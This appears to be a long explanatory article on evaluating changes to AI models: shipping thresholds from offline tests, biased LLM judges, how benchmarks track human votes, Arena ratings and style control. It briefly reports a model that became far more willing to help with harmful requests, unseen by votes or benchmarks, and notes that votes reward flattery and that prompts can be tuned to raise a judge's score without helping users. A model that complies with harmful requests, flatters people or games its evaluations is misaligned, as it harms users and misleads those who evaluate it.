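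The risk that the change does not help is the part of this curve at or below zero. That part is at most α when the mean lies at least z standard deviations above zero, where z = 1.28 for α = 10%. Setting m(x) = z√v and solving for x gives

shipping threshold = μ_S + (z√v − μ_Y) × A / Ω_SY

The threshold for dropping a candidate model uses −z instead of z. Shafie Khorassani and colleagues describe the same calculation for drug trials, where it gives the effect on a surrogate outcome needed to make harm to patients acceptably unlikely.

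For the support agent, A = 4 + 1 = 5 and Ω_SY is about 0.465, so each point of measured offline gain raises the expected online gain by 0.465/5, or 0.093 points. The variance v is 0.09 − 0.465²/5 = 0.0468, and its square root is 0.216. To ship without a live test, the team therefore needs an expected online gain of 1.28 × 0.216, or about 0.277 points. The shipping threshold for the measured offline gain is 0.5 + (0.277 − 0.05)/0.093 = +2.94 points, and the kill threshold is 0.5 + (−0.277 − 0.05)/0.093 = −3.02 points.

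About 14% of changes are above the upper threshold and 6% are below the lower one, so about 20% need no live test. A change with a measured offline gain of 2.0 points still goes to an A/B test because there is a 19% chance that users get no benefit, even though the gain is twice its standard error and many teams would count it as a success. The average risk among changes shipped without a live test is about 5%, because most are well above the upper threshold.

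Schultzberg's figures for other strengths of relationship, again with α = 10%, show how much a team can hope to save:

| True R² | Ship above | Shipped | Killed | Sent to an A/B test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | +4.84 | 2.6% | 0.4% | 97.0% |
| 0.6 | +2.94 | 13.7% | 5.8% | 80.5% |
| 0.9 | +1.85 | 27.3% | 16.0% | 56.7% |

Even with a true R² of 0.9, which few teams could expect, more than half of the changes need a live test, because many have effects so close to zero that a small prediction error can get their direction wrong. A more precise offline test also lowers the shipping threshold. With R² at 0.6, halving the test's standard error lowers the threshold to 2.36 points, while doubling it raises the threshold to 5.18.

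The example is also fairly optimistic, since 57% of its changes truly help. Spotify reports that only about 12% of its A/B tests end in a shipped positive result. Some of the other changes it tested may have had benefits too small to detect, but the figure suggests that real changes can be less promising than those in the example. If the average change lowered resolution by 0.05 points instead of raising it by 0.05, the shipping threshold would rise to about +4.0, and only 6% of changes would clear it.

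A real team must estimate all these quantities from its own launch log. In simulations with 200 past changes and α set to 5%, an average of 3.0% of shipped changes failed to help, but 13% of the simulated logs produced a rule that exceeded the 5% limit. The rule also treats all failures alike, so a change that does nothing counts the same as one that drives many users away. A team that worries about rare but large losses would need a stricter rule or a separate check.

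The calculation depends on assumptions that Schultzberg calls strong, hard to verify and liable to change over time. The assumption that effects follow bell curves matters fairly little. In simulations where true effects had heavier tails or offline effects were skewed, about 4 to 6% of shipped changes failed to help, still under the 10% limit. Uneven judge errors and mixed classes of change are more dangerous.

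### A judge that errs more on one version

An LLM judge's errors have two rates. Its sensitivity is the share of good outputs that it accepts, and its specificity is the share of bad outputs that it rejects. If p is the true share of good outputs, then

observed pass rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Suppose the support agent's true pass rate rises from 63% to 65%, and the judge accepts 90% of good outputs and rejects 95% of bad ones. If the judge's rates are the same for both versions, the measured gain is 1.7 points instead of 2.0. But if the new version writes in an unfamiliar style and the judge accepts only 87% of its good outputs, the measured result is a loss.

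| | Old version | New version, same sensitivity | New version, sensitivity 3 points lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 63% | 65% | 65% |
| Good outputs accepted | 56.70% | 58.50% | 56.55% |
| Bad outputs accepted | 1.85% | 1.75% | 1.75% |
| Observed pass rate | 58.55% | 60.25% | 58.30% |
| Observed change | | +1.70 | −0.25 |

Adding questions doesn't help, because it only makes the wrong estimate more precise. A bias towards the new version would be worse for users. If the judge accepted 93% of the new version's good outputs, a candidate with a true gain of only 1.2 points would appear to gain about 3.0 points and clear the shipping threshold. Language models tend to favour their own writing, so this could happen when a team switches to the model that also serves as its judge.

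Much larger distortions occur in practice. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but two LLM judges put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Both judges were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones when Qwen had written them. A judge would probably treat two checkpoints of one model more alike than these two models, which come from different companies, but teams do replace one company's model with another's.

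If people grade a sample of the same outputs, a team can estimate the judge's error rates and correct the scores, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends. Rearranging the pass-rate formula gives

true pass rate = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the new version's own sensitivity of 87%, this correction turns the observed 58.30% back into 65%. With the old version's 90%, it gives 62.7%, and the team still sees a loss. Fiedler found the same problem on a larger scale. Correcting both models with a single set of error rates put Gemma 33 points behind with one judge and 22 with the other, although Gemma was actually ahead. With such poor judges, even a method that used human labels for each model was inaccurate. It got the direction right but estimated Gemma's lead at 13 to 15 points, about three times the true figure.

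Having people label answers from both versions also uses up some of the savings from skipping a live test. They would have to identify about 2,000 good answers from each version to measure a 3-point difference in sensitivity with a standard error of 1 point. If the team knows only that the judge's error rates differ by no more than 3 points between versions, the observed effect of −0.25 is consistent with any true effect from −3.8 to +3.2.

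### Mixing different kinds of change

The rule assumes that the next change belongs to the same class as past ones, with the same link between offline and online effects. A typical launch log mixes new prompts, new search methods and new models. Pooling them provides more data but can produce a strong correlation that is useless for choosing between changes.

Schultzberg constructs a case with two equally common classes of changes. Within each class, offline and online effects each have a variance of 1 and are uncorrelated. Both effects average −3 in one class and +3 in the other. When the classes are pooled, the difference between their averages adds 9 to each variance, bringing it to 10, and creates a covariance of 9. The pooled squared correlation is therefore 9²/(10 × 10), or 0.81. The offline score shows which class a change belongs to, which the team already knew, but doesn't help the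 team choose between two changes from the same class.

A simulation with less extreme numbers shows the harm from pooling different classes of change. Two classes, modelled loosely on prompt edits and model swaps, had squared correlations of 0.72 and 0.02, and the pooled figure was 0.27. With α at 5%, 9.8% of the changes in the weakly related class shipped without a live test under the pooled rule, and 10.6% of those failed to help users. A rule fitted to that class alone would have required an offline gain of 13.5 points, so every change would have gone to a live test.

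Schultzberg therefore advises teams to define their classes before looking at the correlations and never to pool across them. Each log is then shorter, so its estimates are less certain. A team may also not know that its log contains two classes. In another simulation, one change in five came from a hidden class with a weaker link. The estimated R² was 0.34, close to the true 0.33, but 26% of shipped changes failed to help, well above the limit of 10%.

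Within a single class, how well an early measure predicts the final outcome can also change over time. Buyse and colleagues report that in 10 older trials for advanced colorectal cancer, effects on how long patients lived without their disease getting worse explained 98% of the variation in effects on survival. In 22 more recent trials, the figure was 46%. By then, doctors had more treatments to offer once the disease progressed, so survival depended less on the first drug. Similarly, a better search tool or a new way to reach human staff could weaken the link between a support agent's scores and its customers' results.

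### Failures that go unseen without audits

Following the rule removes the live results that would show it had stopped working. The support-agent team runs live tests only for changes with measured offline effects between −3.02 and +2.94. If offline gains above +2.94 stopped helping users, the team would have no live results for those changes.

This is especially likely if people start optimising for the offline test. A team that keeps rewriting a prompt to raise the judge's score may find wording that does so without helping customers. Schultzberg simulated this with 150 new candidates per period. From the seventh period on, true offline gains beyond 2 points brought smaller online gains and eventually losses. About 19 changes per period still shipped under the rule, and 31% of them failed to help, three times the limit it was supposed to guarantee. A statistical monitor of the remaining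 A/B tests detected the problem in only 1.7% of the simulated runs.

The remedy is to audit the rule by running live tests on a random share of the changes it would ship without one. In the support-agent example, shipped changes should raise resolution by 0.38 points on average, so the team can check whether audited launches do. When the simulated team audited 40% of shipped changes, the monitor detected the failure in 96% of runs, typically 3.5 periods after it began.

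An audit doesn't have to delay a launch, because the team can release the change and keep a small random group of users on the old version. But audits reduce the number of live tests the team avoids. If the support-agent team ships 14% of its changes by the rule and audits 40% of those, it would still test about 86% of its changes live before launch and audit about another 6% afterward. The best audit rate is an open question.

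### The Upworthy headlines

Schultzberg tried the full method on public data from Upworthy, a US website that ran thousands of randomised headline tests between 2013 and 2015. Each visitor saw one of several headlines for the same article, sometimes with a picture, and could click to read it. According to *LOLA* (2024), the average test had between four and five versions, each shown about 3,600 times, and 1.52% of those showings led to a click.

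Schultzberg took one headline change from each of 183 tests, excluding tests run while Upworthy's randomisation was faulty and tests with too few showings. GPT-4o-mini rated every headline five times, from 0 to 100, on how clearly it told readers what they would get without withholding the point to force a click. The offline effect was the difference in rating between the two headlines, and the online effect was the difference in click rate.

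Both measurements were fairly precise, with reliabilities of 0.93 offline and 0.74 online, so noise could reduce any squared correlation by only about a third. After correction for noise, R² was still only 0.023. With α at 10%, the threshold for shipping without a test was 134 points, but the largest possible gain was 100. All 183 changes therefore needed an A/B test, which is the safe result when the correlation is this weak. Schultzberg also split the changes into ten classes by the kind of wording that differed, but each class had only 9 to 27 changes, and none showed a clear relationship.

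The judge rated how informative the headlines were, while readers decided whether to click. A headline that holds something back can attract clicks because it is less informative, so a weak correlation is not surprising. Schultzberg acknowledges the mismatch and says that a judge asked about engagement might do better. The result shows that precise measurements alone don't make an offline test predictive, but it is poor evidence about how well a suitable offline test could work.

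Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, asked models directly about clicks, using 2,892 pairs of Upworthy headlines with clearly different click rates. Guessing would be right half the time. Qwen3-8B, a small model, picked the winner in 53.7% of pairs when asked which headline it would click. Claude Opus 5.5 picked the winner in 72.1% when asked which headline got more clicks. After Jung and An trained Qwen3-8B on clicks from earlier tests, it picked the winner in 86.5%. Before training, one of its mistakes was to favour headlines with question marks, which tended to lose.

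The objection is therefore largely right, because headlines contain a lot of information about clicks and a model can learn to use it. But Jung and An chose the most clearly separated pair of headlines in each test and left out tests without a clearly separated pair, so their accuracy is probably higher than a team would get on ordinary changes, many of which make little difference. Picking the winner is also easier than predicting the size of an effect. When *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* replaced Upworthy's readers with a language model, the model's raw answers recovered only 39% of the effect on human readers. Calibrating those answers against human results closed the gap.

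Both improvements relied on results from real readers. Jung and An trained their model on data from thousands of past headline tests, and a site that had always skipped live tests would not have that data. The gain also depended on what they were predicting. For time spent watching short videos, their trained model was right only 56% of the time without information about the viewer, and adding the viewer's history barely helped.

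## Whether benchmark scores predict human preference across models

The ship, test or kill rule needs a log of past changes with live results. A team without one may turn to published comparisons of benchmarks with human votes, but these measure whether benchmarks rank different models in the same order as people do. The two rankings often roughly agree when the models differ widely. A release decision usually concerns two versions of one model, and there is little evidence for that case, and what exists is less encouraging.

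### From question to score

GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions with four options each, is a typical benchmark. A program puts each question into a prompt that specifies the form of the answer, and the model writes a reply, up to a length limit. A second program finds the chosen letter in the reply and compares it with the key. The score is the share of matches. Coding benchmarks run tests on the model's code instead, and many chat benchmarks use an LLM judge. Details of every step can change the score without changing how useful the model is.

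Contamination occurs when a model's training data contains the test questions. Suppose a model would score 80% on a 500-question benchmark, but 50 of the questions leaked and it gets all of those right. Its score rises to 82%, and users gain nothing. This can happen without dishonesty. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave ten AI agents six days to turn the same base model, a language model not yet trained to act as an assistant, into an assistant. The rules banned training on test questions, but the agents relied heavily on public data sets, and two found benchmark questions in their training data. One of them deleted about 206,000 rows while removing the questions. New questions avoid the problem but are scarce. The 2026 edition of AIME, a US school mathematics competition, has only 30, so if a model gets half of them right, its score has a standard error of about 9 percentage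 points.

A benchmark saturates when the best models get almost everything right, so the differences between their scores are mostly noise. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, looked at pairs of models that had each succeeded in at least 171 of 180 attempts at competition mathematics problems and differed by one success. In a second set of attempts at the same problems, the order reversed in 8 of 32 comparisons. Replacing an old benchmark can make older models harder to compare with newer ones, because the older models often have no score on the new benchmark.

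The wording of the prompt can matter more than the choice of model. In *Copilot Arena*, Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked chat models to fill gaps in existing code. Most errors were duplicated code or bad formatting, and few were faulty logic. When they told the models to repeat some of the surrounding code and then deleted the repetition automatically, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 56.1% to 73.0% and Llama 3.1 70B's from 7.4% to 49%. A product that uses the better prompt gets the same benefit, so a benchmark is a fair guide to a product only if both prompt the model in the same way.

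The program that extracts the answer can also fail. One model in *RSI Arena* left out the required last line, which gives the chosen letter, in 1,504 of 1,584 replies to GPQA Diamond. It scored 2.3%, although guessing would give 25%. Other faults inflate scores. *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that τ-bench, a test of simulated customer service, counted empty replies as successes, and that SWE-bench Verified ran too few tests on the submitted code. Such faults can make an agent's performance look up to 100% better or worse, in relative terms, than it is.

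When an LLM judge does the scoring, the results depend partly on which judge is used. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, had two judges grade the accuracy of the same answers as low, middling or high. The judges agreed on about 81% of the answers. Some of that agreement would be expected by chance. About 69% of the main judge's grades were high, and two judges grading at random in the same proportions as the main judge would agree on just over half of the answers.

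Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena, is a public website where visitors vote between answers from two anonymous models. It converts the votes into ratings, on which a 100-point lead means an expected win rate of 64%. *JudgeArena* (2026) replaced the human votes in 2,000 Arena comparisons among 20 models with an LLM judge's verdicts. With the default judge, the ratings were off by 54 points on average. An error of that size in the gap between two evenly matched models would give one of them a predicted win rate of 58%.

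Many of these benchmarks compare every model with one fixed opponent, so their rankings also depend on the opponent. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) tried different opponents and compared each resulting ranking with Arena's using Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau averaged 0.48, meaning the rankings agreed on 74% of pairs. It was 0.51 with Gemma 3 27B as the opponent and 0.43 with Athene V2 Chat.

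### Four Llama 2 models

Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025), in *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models*, compared 160 benchmarks with an unusually large set of human judgements, but for only four models. These were chat models from Meta's 2023 Llama 2 family, with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters. In total, 2,104 paid annotators compared them with GPT-3.5 on 11,291 single-turn samples and 2,081 conversations of 3 to 15 turns. At least three people rated each comparison on a seven-point scale. The researchers averaged the ratings into 55 scores per model, for areas such as factual questions, coding and safety, and correlated each score with each benchmark.

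Most benchmarks correlated strongly with human ratings in most areas. Parts of MMLU and several tests of common sense and reading were among the most strongly correlated. Ratings for safety, adversarial dishonesty and adversarial harmfulness fell as benchmark scores rose. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that more capable models may break safety rules more easily, or that the safety tests are not very good. Ratings for language assistance and open question answering were uncorrelated with most benchmarks. The result for open question answering surprised them, because some of the benchmarks consist of open questions. They also predicted each model's human ratings from its benchmark scores, using a formula fitted to the other three models, and most of the predictions were close.

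Data from four models of one family can't support much of this. The models differ in size, so any two measures that rise with size will rank them identically. The electricity a model uses per answer would probably have correlated with human ratings about as well as most of the benchmarks did. Even two unrelated measures would rank four models identically one time in 24, and the study has 8,800 pairs of benchmark and human score. A correlation of 0.9 from four models has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.45 to above 0.99. Schaeffer and colleagues also report that three underlying dimensions account for all the correlations, but correlations across four models can never yield more than three. They warn against reading too much into their predictions because the sample is so small. The models and GPT-3.5 are long obsolete, so the study is now mainly of historical interest.

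### Studies with more models

Later studies mostly compare benchmarks with arena ratings, which have distortions of their own, such as voters' preference for long answers. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) used about 127,000 votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. *Putting HUMANS first* (2026) compared benchmark scores with users' satisfaction for audio models. Chi and colleagues collected votes inside programmers' code editors, and Huang and colleagues ran an arena for the ten models their agents had trained.

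The table shows rank correlations, except for the audio study. A correlation of 1 means that both measures put the models in the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order. The 95% intervals are approximate and account only for the number of models.

| Study | Benchmark | Models | Correlation | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zilinskas and colleagues | Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.72 | 0.52 to 0.84 |
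| Zilinskas and colleagues | GPQA Diamond | 32 | 0.75 | 0.55 to 0.87 |
| Zilinskas and colleagues | LiveBench | 17 | 0.42 | −0.08 to 0.75 |
| *Putting HUMANS first* | audio tasks | 7 | 0.85 | 0.27 to 0.98 |
| Chi and colleagues | three coding benchmarks | 8 to 10 | −0.15 to 0.10 | about −0.7 to 0.7 |
| Huang and colleagues, first round | median of 12 benchmarks | 10 | 0.73 | 0.19 to 0.93 |
| Huang and colleagues, second round | median of 12 benchmarks | 10 | 0.30 | −0.41 to 0.78 |

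The French figures are the most informative because they cover the most models. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, predicted French votes at 0.72. Arena's ranking, which is based on a different set of human votes, predicted them at 0.79 over 49 models. The index therefore did almost as well as Arena's ranking, although the two comparisons cover different models.

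In the code editors, 1,642 users cast 11,604 votes by accepting one of two suggested completions. The three coding benchmarks showed almost no relation to these votes, while Arena's coding ranking correlated with them at 0.62. Chi and colleagues attribute this to a difference in tasks, since their users mostly needed models to fill gaps in existing code, whereas benchmarks tend to pose self-contained problems like those in job interviews. This explanation is plausible. However, with only ten models, the 95% confidence interval around 0.62 runs from about 0 to 0.9, so the data can't establish that Arena votes predict these users' preferences better than the benchmarks do.

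A benchmark's content seems to affect how well its scores predict human preference. *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) found that Basque benchmarks correlated above 0.80 with ratings from a Basque arena, while Spanish ones showed no correlation on average. In *RSI Arena*, the model with the best AIME score came eighth of ten in the human ratings. It reasoned at such length that 8.6% of its arena answers hit the length limit before it had finished, and the site had to prompt it for a final answer. But it is hard to predict which benchmarks will match human ratings. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) found that GPQA aligned only weakly with Arena over 13 models, whereas its harder subset, GPQA Diamond, has the highest correlation of the three French rows.

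Some benchmarks are designed to match human rankings. WildBench, which has an LLM judge grade answers to real chat requests, correlated at 0.95 with the first round of human ratings in *RSI Arena* and at 0.79 with the second. Some decline was likely because 0.95 was the highest of 20 correlations, and the highest of many estimates tends to be too high (the winner's curse). *DR-Arena* (2026), an automated test of research agents, reports a rank correlation of 0.94 with human votes. Two rankings of six models would produce that figure if they differed only in the order of one neighbouring pair. The ordinary correlation between the scores was only 0.74.

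*Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) describes a more direct approach, which is to rebuild a benchmark's question set until the benchmark ranks models as people do. With thousands of questions and a few dozen models, however, some selection of questions will reproduce almost any ranking. The match is evidence that the benchmark predicts human preference only if it also holds for models that weren't used to select the questions.

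Average rankings also hide differences between users. Fradkin and colleagues used about 115,000 Arena votes to estimate how much users value accuracy, length, formatting and other traits. They then simulated a system that picks, for each user and prompt, the best of ten models' answers. It would win 65% of comparisons with the single best model, even though the models it picked averaged 63 on a benchmark index and the single best model scored 70. This win rate comes from a statistical model of past votes, so a live system might do worse. Fradkin and colleagues also found that only 9% of the variation in judged accuracy was between models, while the rest was among answers from the same model.

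### Why distant models agree and close ones may not

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on most others. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that one general factor explained 75% of the variation in scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) puts the share at 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks. Because of this overlap, *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) could predict a model's scores on 35 of 49 benchmarks from some of its other scores, with a typical error below 15%.

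Part of this factor is progress over time. Newer models are generally built with more computing power and beat older ones on almost everything. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and notes that models released far apart in time will rank in the same order on almost any benchmark. People also tend to prefer newer models. A correlation of 0.7 between benchmarks and votes may therefore reflect little more than recent models doing better on both.

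Agreement weakens when the models are close. *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (Perlitz, Gera and colleagues, 2024) compared random sets of models with sets of neighbours in the rankings. Benchmarks agreed less about the neighbours, especially in small sets, and almost never agreed on the top three. In figures that *LivingArena* (2026) collected in June 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 94.2% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 (93.8%) and Claude Opus 4.6 (92.4%). Arena's voters ranked the three in the reverse order. Lin and Lin used eight benchmarks to predict which of two closely ranked recent models would do better on a ninth, and were right about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Half of those pairs differed by more than 6.5 points on the ninth benchmark, which would be a wide gap between two checkpoints of the same model.

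An invented example shows how much the two situations can differ. It has three model families with four versions each. Each cell gives a benchmark score followed by the win rate against a fixed opponent, both in per cent.

| | Family A | Family B | Family C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 48 / 31 | 63 / 47 | 78 / 61 |
| Version 2 | 49 / 28 | 64 / 50 | 79 / 58 |
| Version 3 | 51 / 32 | 66 / 46 | 81 / 62 |
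| Version 4 | 52 / 29 | 67 / 49 | 82 / 59 |
| Correlation within the family | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Across all twelve models the correlation is 0.98, because family C beats B and B beats A on both measures, but within each family it is exactly zero. A team that used the benchmark to choose a version from family C would release version 4, which has a win rate of 59%, instead of version 3, which has 62%. Pooling different classes of change in a launch log can mislead in the same way.

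The team also can't calculate the correlation within a model family from the correlation across families. The formula for range restriction assumes that the traits a benchmark doesn't measure vary as much among the selected models as in the full pool. Versions of one model share most of those traits, so the correlation within a family depends on how the latest changes affected the model.

The second round of *RSI Arena* more closely resembles a release decision. Each agent received the votes on its own model and had three more days to improve it. Huang and colleagues then compared the change in each model's benchmark results with the change in its human rating, measured against a fixed reference model and adjusted for length and formatting. The correlation was −0.19, but with ten models the interval runs from about −0.7 to 0.5. Noise in both rounds would also weaken the measured correlation,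 so a moderate positive relationship remains possible. The agents were also learning from votes, so they probably favoured changes that voters would notice.

The individual cases explain some of the mismatch. One model's median answer grew from 61 to 508 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and its human rating rose by 172 points while its benchmark results barely changed. Another model's rating rose by 68 points while its benchmark results fell sharply, mostly because it had stopped ending its answers in the form that the scoring programs need, though voters could still read them. The same model also became much more willing to help with harmful requests, which neither the votes nor the 12 capability benchmarks would have revealed. Its score on StrongREJECT, a safety benchmark on which lower is better, rose from 2.6 to 24.5.

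## What raters reward in side-by-side comparisons

In the invented example, raters chose the longer, warmer answers about government forms 56% of the time, although those answers were no more accurate. Real raters also tend to favour longer answers. A vote records only which answer someone chose, so it is hard to tell whether a long answer won because it was more complete or because it looked more thorough.

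### From two answers to a vote

Meta takes many of the prompts for its comparisons from users' chats with its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* describes how the company removes near-duplicates, keeps at least 10% of the sample for opening messages, and limits each character to 3% of it. On a public arena, voters write their own prompts, so the sample depends on who visits and what they ask.

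The rater sees answers from two models without the models' names. Arena reveals the names only after the vote, and according to its *FAQ*, votes don't count towards the ranking if users picked the two models themselves. Placing the models on the left or right at random keeps raters' preference for one side from helping either model. This preference is tiny in ordinary Arena votes, where Fradkin and colleagues estimate that an answer gains about half a percentage point by appearing on the right.

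Arena also lets voters call a tie or mark both answers as bad. In Fradkin and colleagues' sample, 17% of votes were ties and 15% were "both bad". The win rate depends on how ties are counted. A candidate that wins 40% of comparisons, loses 30% and ties 30% has a win rate of 55% if each tie counts as half a win, and 57% if ties are left out. Fradkin and colleagues count ties as half-wins, while Zilinskas and colleagues leave them out of their French data.

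### From votes to ratings

When a hundred models compete, many pairs rarely or never meet, so win rates alone can't rank them. Arenas use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor a strength β and assumes that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B))

A program finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Only differences in strength matter, so an arena can set the average rating to any number, such as 1,000. Arenas usually multiply strengths by 400/ln 10, or about 174, so that a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning.

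The candidate in the forms example won 56% of its comparisons with the old version. This converts to a lead of 42 points:

- odds = 0.56/0.44 = 1.273
- difference in strength = ln 1.273 = 0.241
- difference in points = 174 × 0.241 = 42

A 42-point lead gives a win rate of 1/(1 + 10^(−42/400)), or 0.56. With 1,000 comparisons, the 95% interval for the win rate runs from about 52.9% to 59.1%, which corresponds to a lead of 20 to 64 points. Several models on a leaderboard can fall within a range that wide, so Arena shows each model's rank with the best and worst ranks consistent with the intervals.

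The Bradley–Terry model also predicts comparisons that nobody has made. If a third version beats the candidate 56% of the time, the model puts that version 84 points ahead of the original, which implies a 62% win rate. The prediction holds only if strengths add up. If raters weigh different traits in each pairing, three versions could beat one another in a circle, which no set of strengths can reproduce. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) points out that the model also assumes that the recorded comparisons are a fair sample and that chains of comparisons connect all the competitors.

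### Length, formatting and tone

Fradkin and colleagues extended the Bradley–Terry model to estimate how much each trait of an answer helps it win when the other measured traits stay the same. An LLM judge scored accuracy from 0 to 10, and another LLM labelled tone and hedging. The table shows their estimates as win rates for a voter with average tastes.

| Difference from an otherwise identical answer | Expected win rate |
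|---|---|
| Accuracy score of 7 instead of 3 | 73% |
| One standard deviation longer | 60% |
| Accuracy score of 10 instead of 7 | 57% |
| Contains a table | 54% |
| Contains emoji | 52% |
| Positive tone | 51% |
| Assertive wording | 49% |
| Tentative wording | 48% |

Most answers in the sample had between 81 and 1,700 tokens, which suggests that an increase of one standard deviation in length makes an answer slightly more than three times as long. Tripling the length therefore helped more than raising accuracy from 7 to 10. The real difference is probably smaller, because errors in the judge's scores make accuracy look less valuable than it is. Some of the benefit of length may also come from completeness, which the accuracy score doesn't fully capture.

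Confidence and warmth had little effect on average, but the labels are crude. A cheerful greeting and praise for a bad idea can both count as positive tone. Neither Fradkin and colleagues nor Zilinskas and colleagues measured whether an answer agreed with the voter's view, and tone is a poor substitute because a warm answer can still correct a voter's mistake. Agreement probably matters more to voters who wrote the prompt than to annotators reading a stranger's conversation.

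Presentation was also linked to winning in the French votes. With other traits held equal, a one-standard-deviation lead in bold text went with 11% higher odds of winning, which turns an even contest into a 52.6% win rate. The same lead went with 8% higher odds for length and 17% for variety of vocabulary. Length appears weaker than on Arena partly because the French analysis includes a second vocabulary measure, which falls automatically as a text gets longer and absorbs some of the effect. Extra length went with 45% higher odds of winning among answers of below-median length, but only 6% among longer ones.

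Individual voters' tastes differ widely from these averages. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that 42% of Arena's voters prefer an answer without a table, 46% dislike emoji and 9% prefer shorter answers. Preferences may also depend on the stage of the conversation. In the French data, bold text was associated with 16% higher odds of winning after a single message, but only 3% higher odds in longer conversations. However, users decide whether to continue, so the two groups may differ in other ways.

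Both studies observed votes without changing the answers, so they can't show that length or bold text caused a win. *JudgmentBench* (2026) came closer to an experiment. It generated answers of different quality, and the better answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons. People picked the better answer only 66.9% of the time, so they weren't simply choosing the longer one. Some annotators later judged the same pairs again with the lengths reversed. Shortening an answer usually removes some of its content, though, and *JudgmentBench* acknowledges that even this design can't separate a bias towards length from a preference for quality.

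### Style control

A leaderboard can estimate the effects of presentation and subtract them. LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran Arena, introduced this adjustment, called style control, for four features: answer length and the numbers of headers, bold passages and list items. It adds a term for each feature to the Bradley–Terry model:

log-odds that A beats B = β_A − β_B + γ₁d₁ + γ₂d₂ + …

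Each d is the difference between the two answers in one feature, and each γ is the estimated effect of that feature. Because every model has its own β, the γs depend on how each model's own answers vary, as in votes where a model that usually writes short answers wrote a long one.

Suppose that raters in the forms example favor length as much as Arena's voters do, by 0.39 log-odds per standard deviation. The new answers are 2.5 times as long as the old ones, or about 0.77 standard deviations longer, which would add 0.30 to the candidate's log-odds of winning. Its lead was only 0.24, so adjusting for length puts it slightly behind and lowers its win rate from 56% to 48.5%.

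Real rankings can change just as much. On Compar:IA's live leaderboard on 27 July 2026, turning on style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th. Zilinskas and colleagues found no evidence that the adjusted order is a better guide to ability, though it may look more plausible. In their data, adjusting for formatting slightly lowered the ranking's correlation with each of the seven capability benchmarks they checked, although none of the drops was statistically clear.

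Good models may also write well-organised answers, in which case style control removes part of their real advantage. Zilinskas and colleagues conclude that only an experiment that varies presentation while keeping content fixed could separate real differences in quality from raters' bias towards style. They recommend publishing rankings with and without style control.

Style control doesn't adjust for traits it doesn't measure, so a model keeps any votes it wins by flattering users or agreeing with their mistakes. Developers who know which features are controlled can also work on others. Using a single γ per feature assumes that the feature has the same effect across all topics. In the French data, bold text was associated with 64% higher odds of winning in conversations about politics and 15% higher odds in those about education, though the estimates for smaller topics are imprecise.

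### Disagreement among raters

Teams often have one person judge each pair to save money. Meta tested how this affects a reward model, a model that predicts which answer people will prefer. Three annotators judged each pair in a sample of users' conversations. The researchers then trained reward models on different versions of these labels and tested them against one annotator's choice, picked at random, and against choices on which all three agreed.

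| Reward model | Accuracy against one annotator | Accuracy against unanimous labels |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 59.0% | 66.8% |
| Trained on one random label per pair | 60.2% | 71.0% |
| Trained on unanimous labels only | 59.0% | 70.9% |

The training seemed to add almost nothing when measured against single labels, but it added about four points against unanimous labels. Noise in the labels can produce this pattern. Suppose every pair has a right answer and each annotator independently finds it 70% of the time. Even a perfect reward model would match single labels only 70% of the time, and a true gain of 4 points would appear as 4 × (2 × 0.7 − 1), or 1.6 points. When three such annotators agree, they are right 93% of the time, so the same gain would appear as 3.4 points.

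This kind of noise also pulls win rates towards 50%. If a candidate is truly better on 60% of prompts, these annotators would give it a win rate of 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 54%. Detecting the smaller lead takes about six times as many comparisons.

Using only unanimous labels leaves out the harder pairs. Three annotators who are each right 70% of the time would all agree on 37% of pairs, and two versions of one model may differ mostly on the other 63%. Some disagreement also reflects real differences in taste. If 42% of people would rather not see a table, adding raters will only measure the split more precisely. A team that drops every contested pair won't notice that a candidate model pleases some users and annoys others.

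In Meta's experiment, training on one label per pair worked as well as training on unanimous labels, apparently because the model could average out the noise over many pairs. *CharacterFlywheel* warns that this may not hold for tasks that need factual precision, since the annotators judged how engaging the replies were.

### Finished transcripts and live chat

Meta collects preferences in two ways. In static rating, an annotator reads an existing conversation and compares possible final replies. In live rating, the annotator chats with a character and sees two replies at every turn. When Meta compares two model versions in live chat, software picks one of the two replies at random to continue the conversation, regardless of which one the annotator preferred. This keeps the conversation history from favouring either version.

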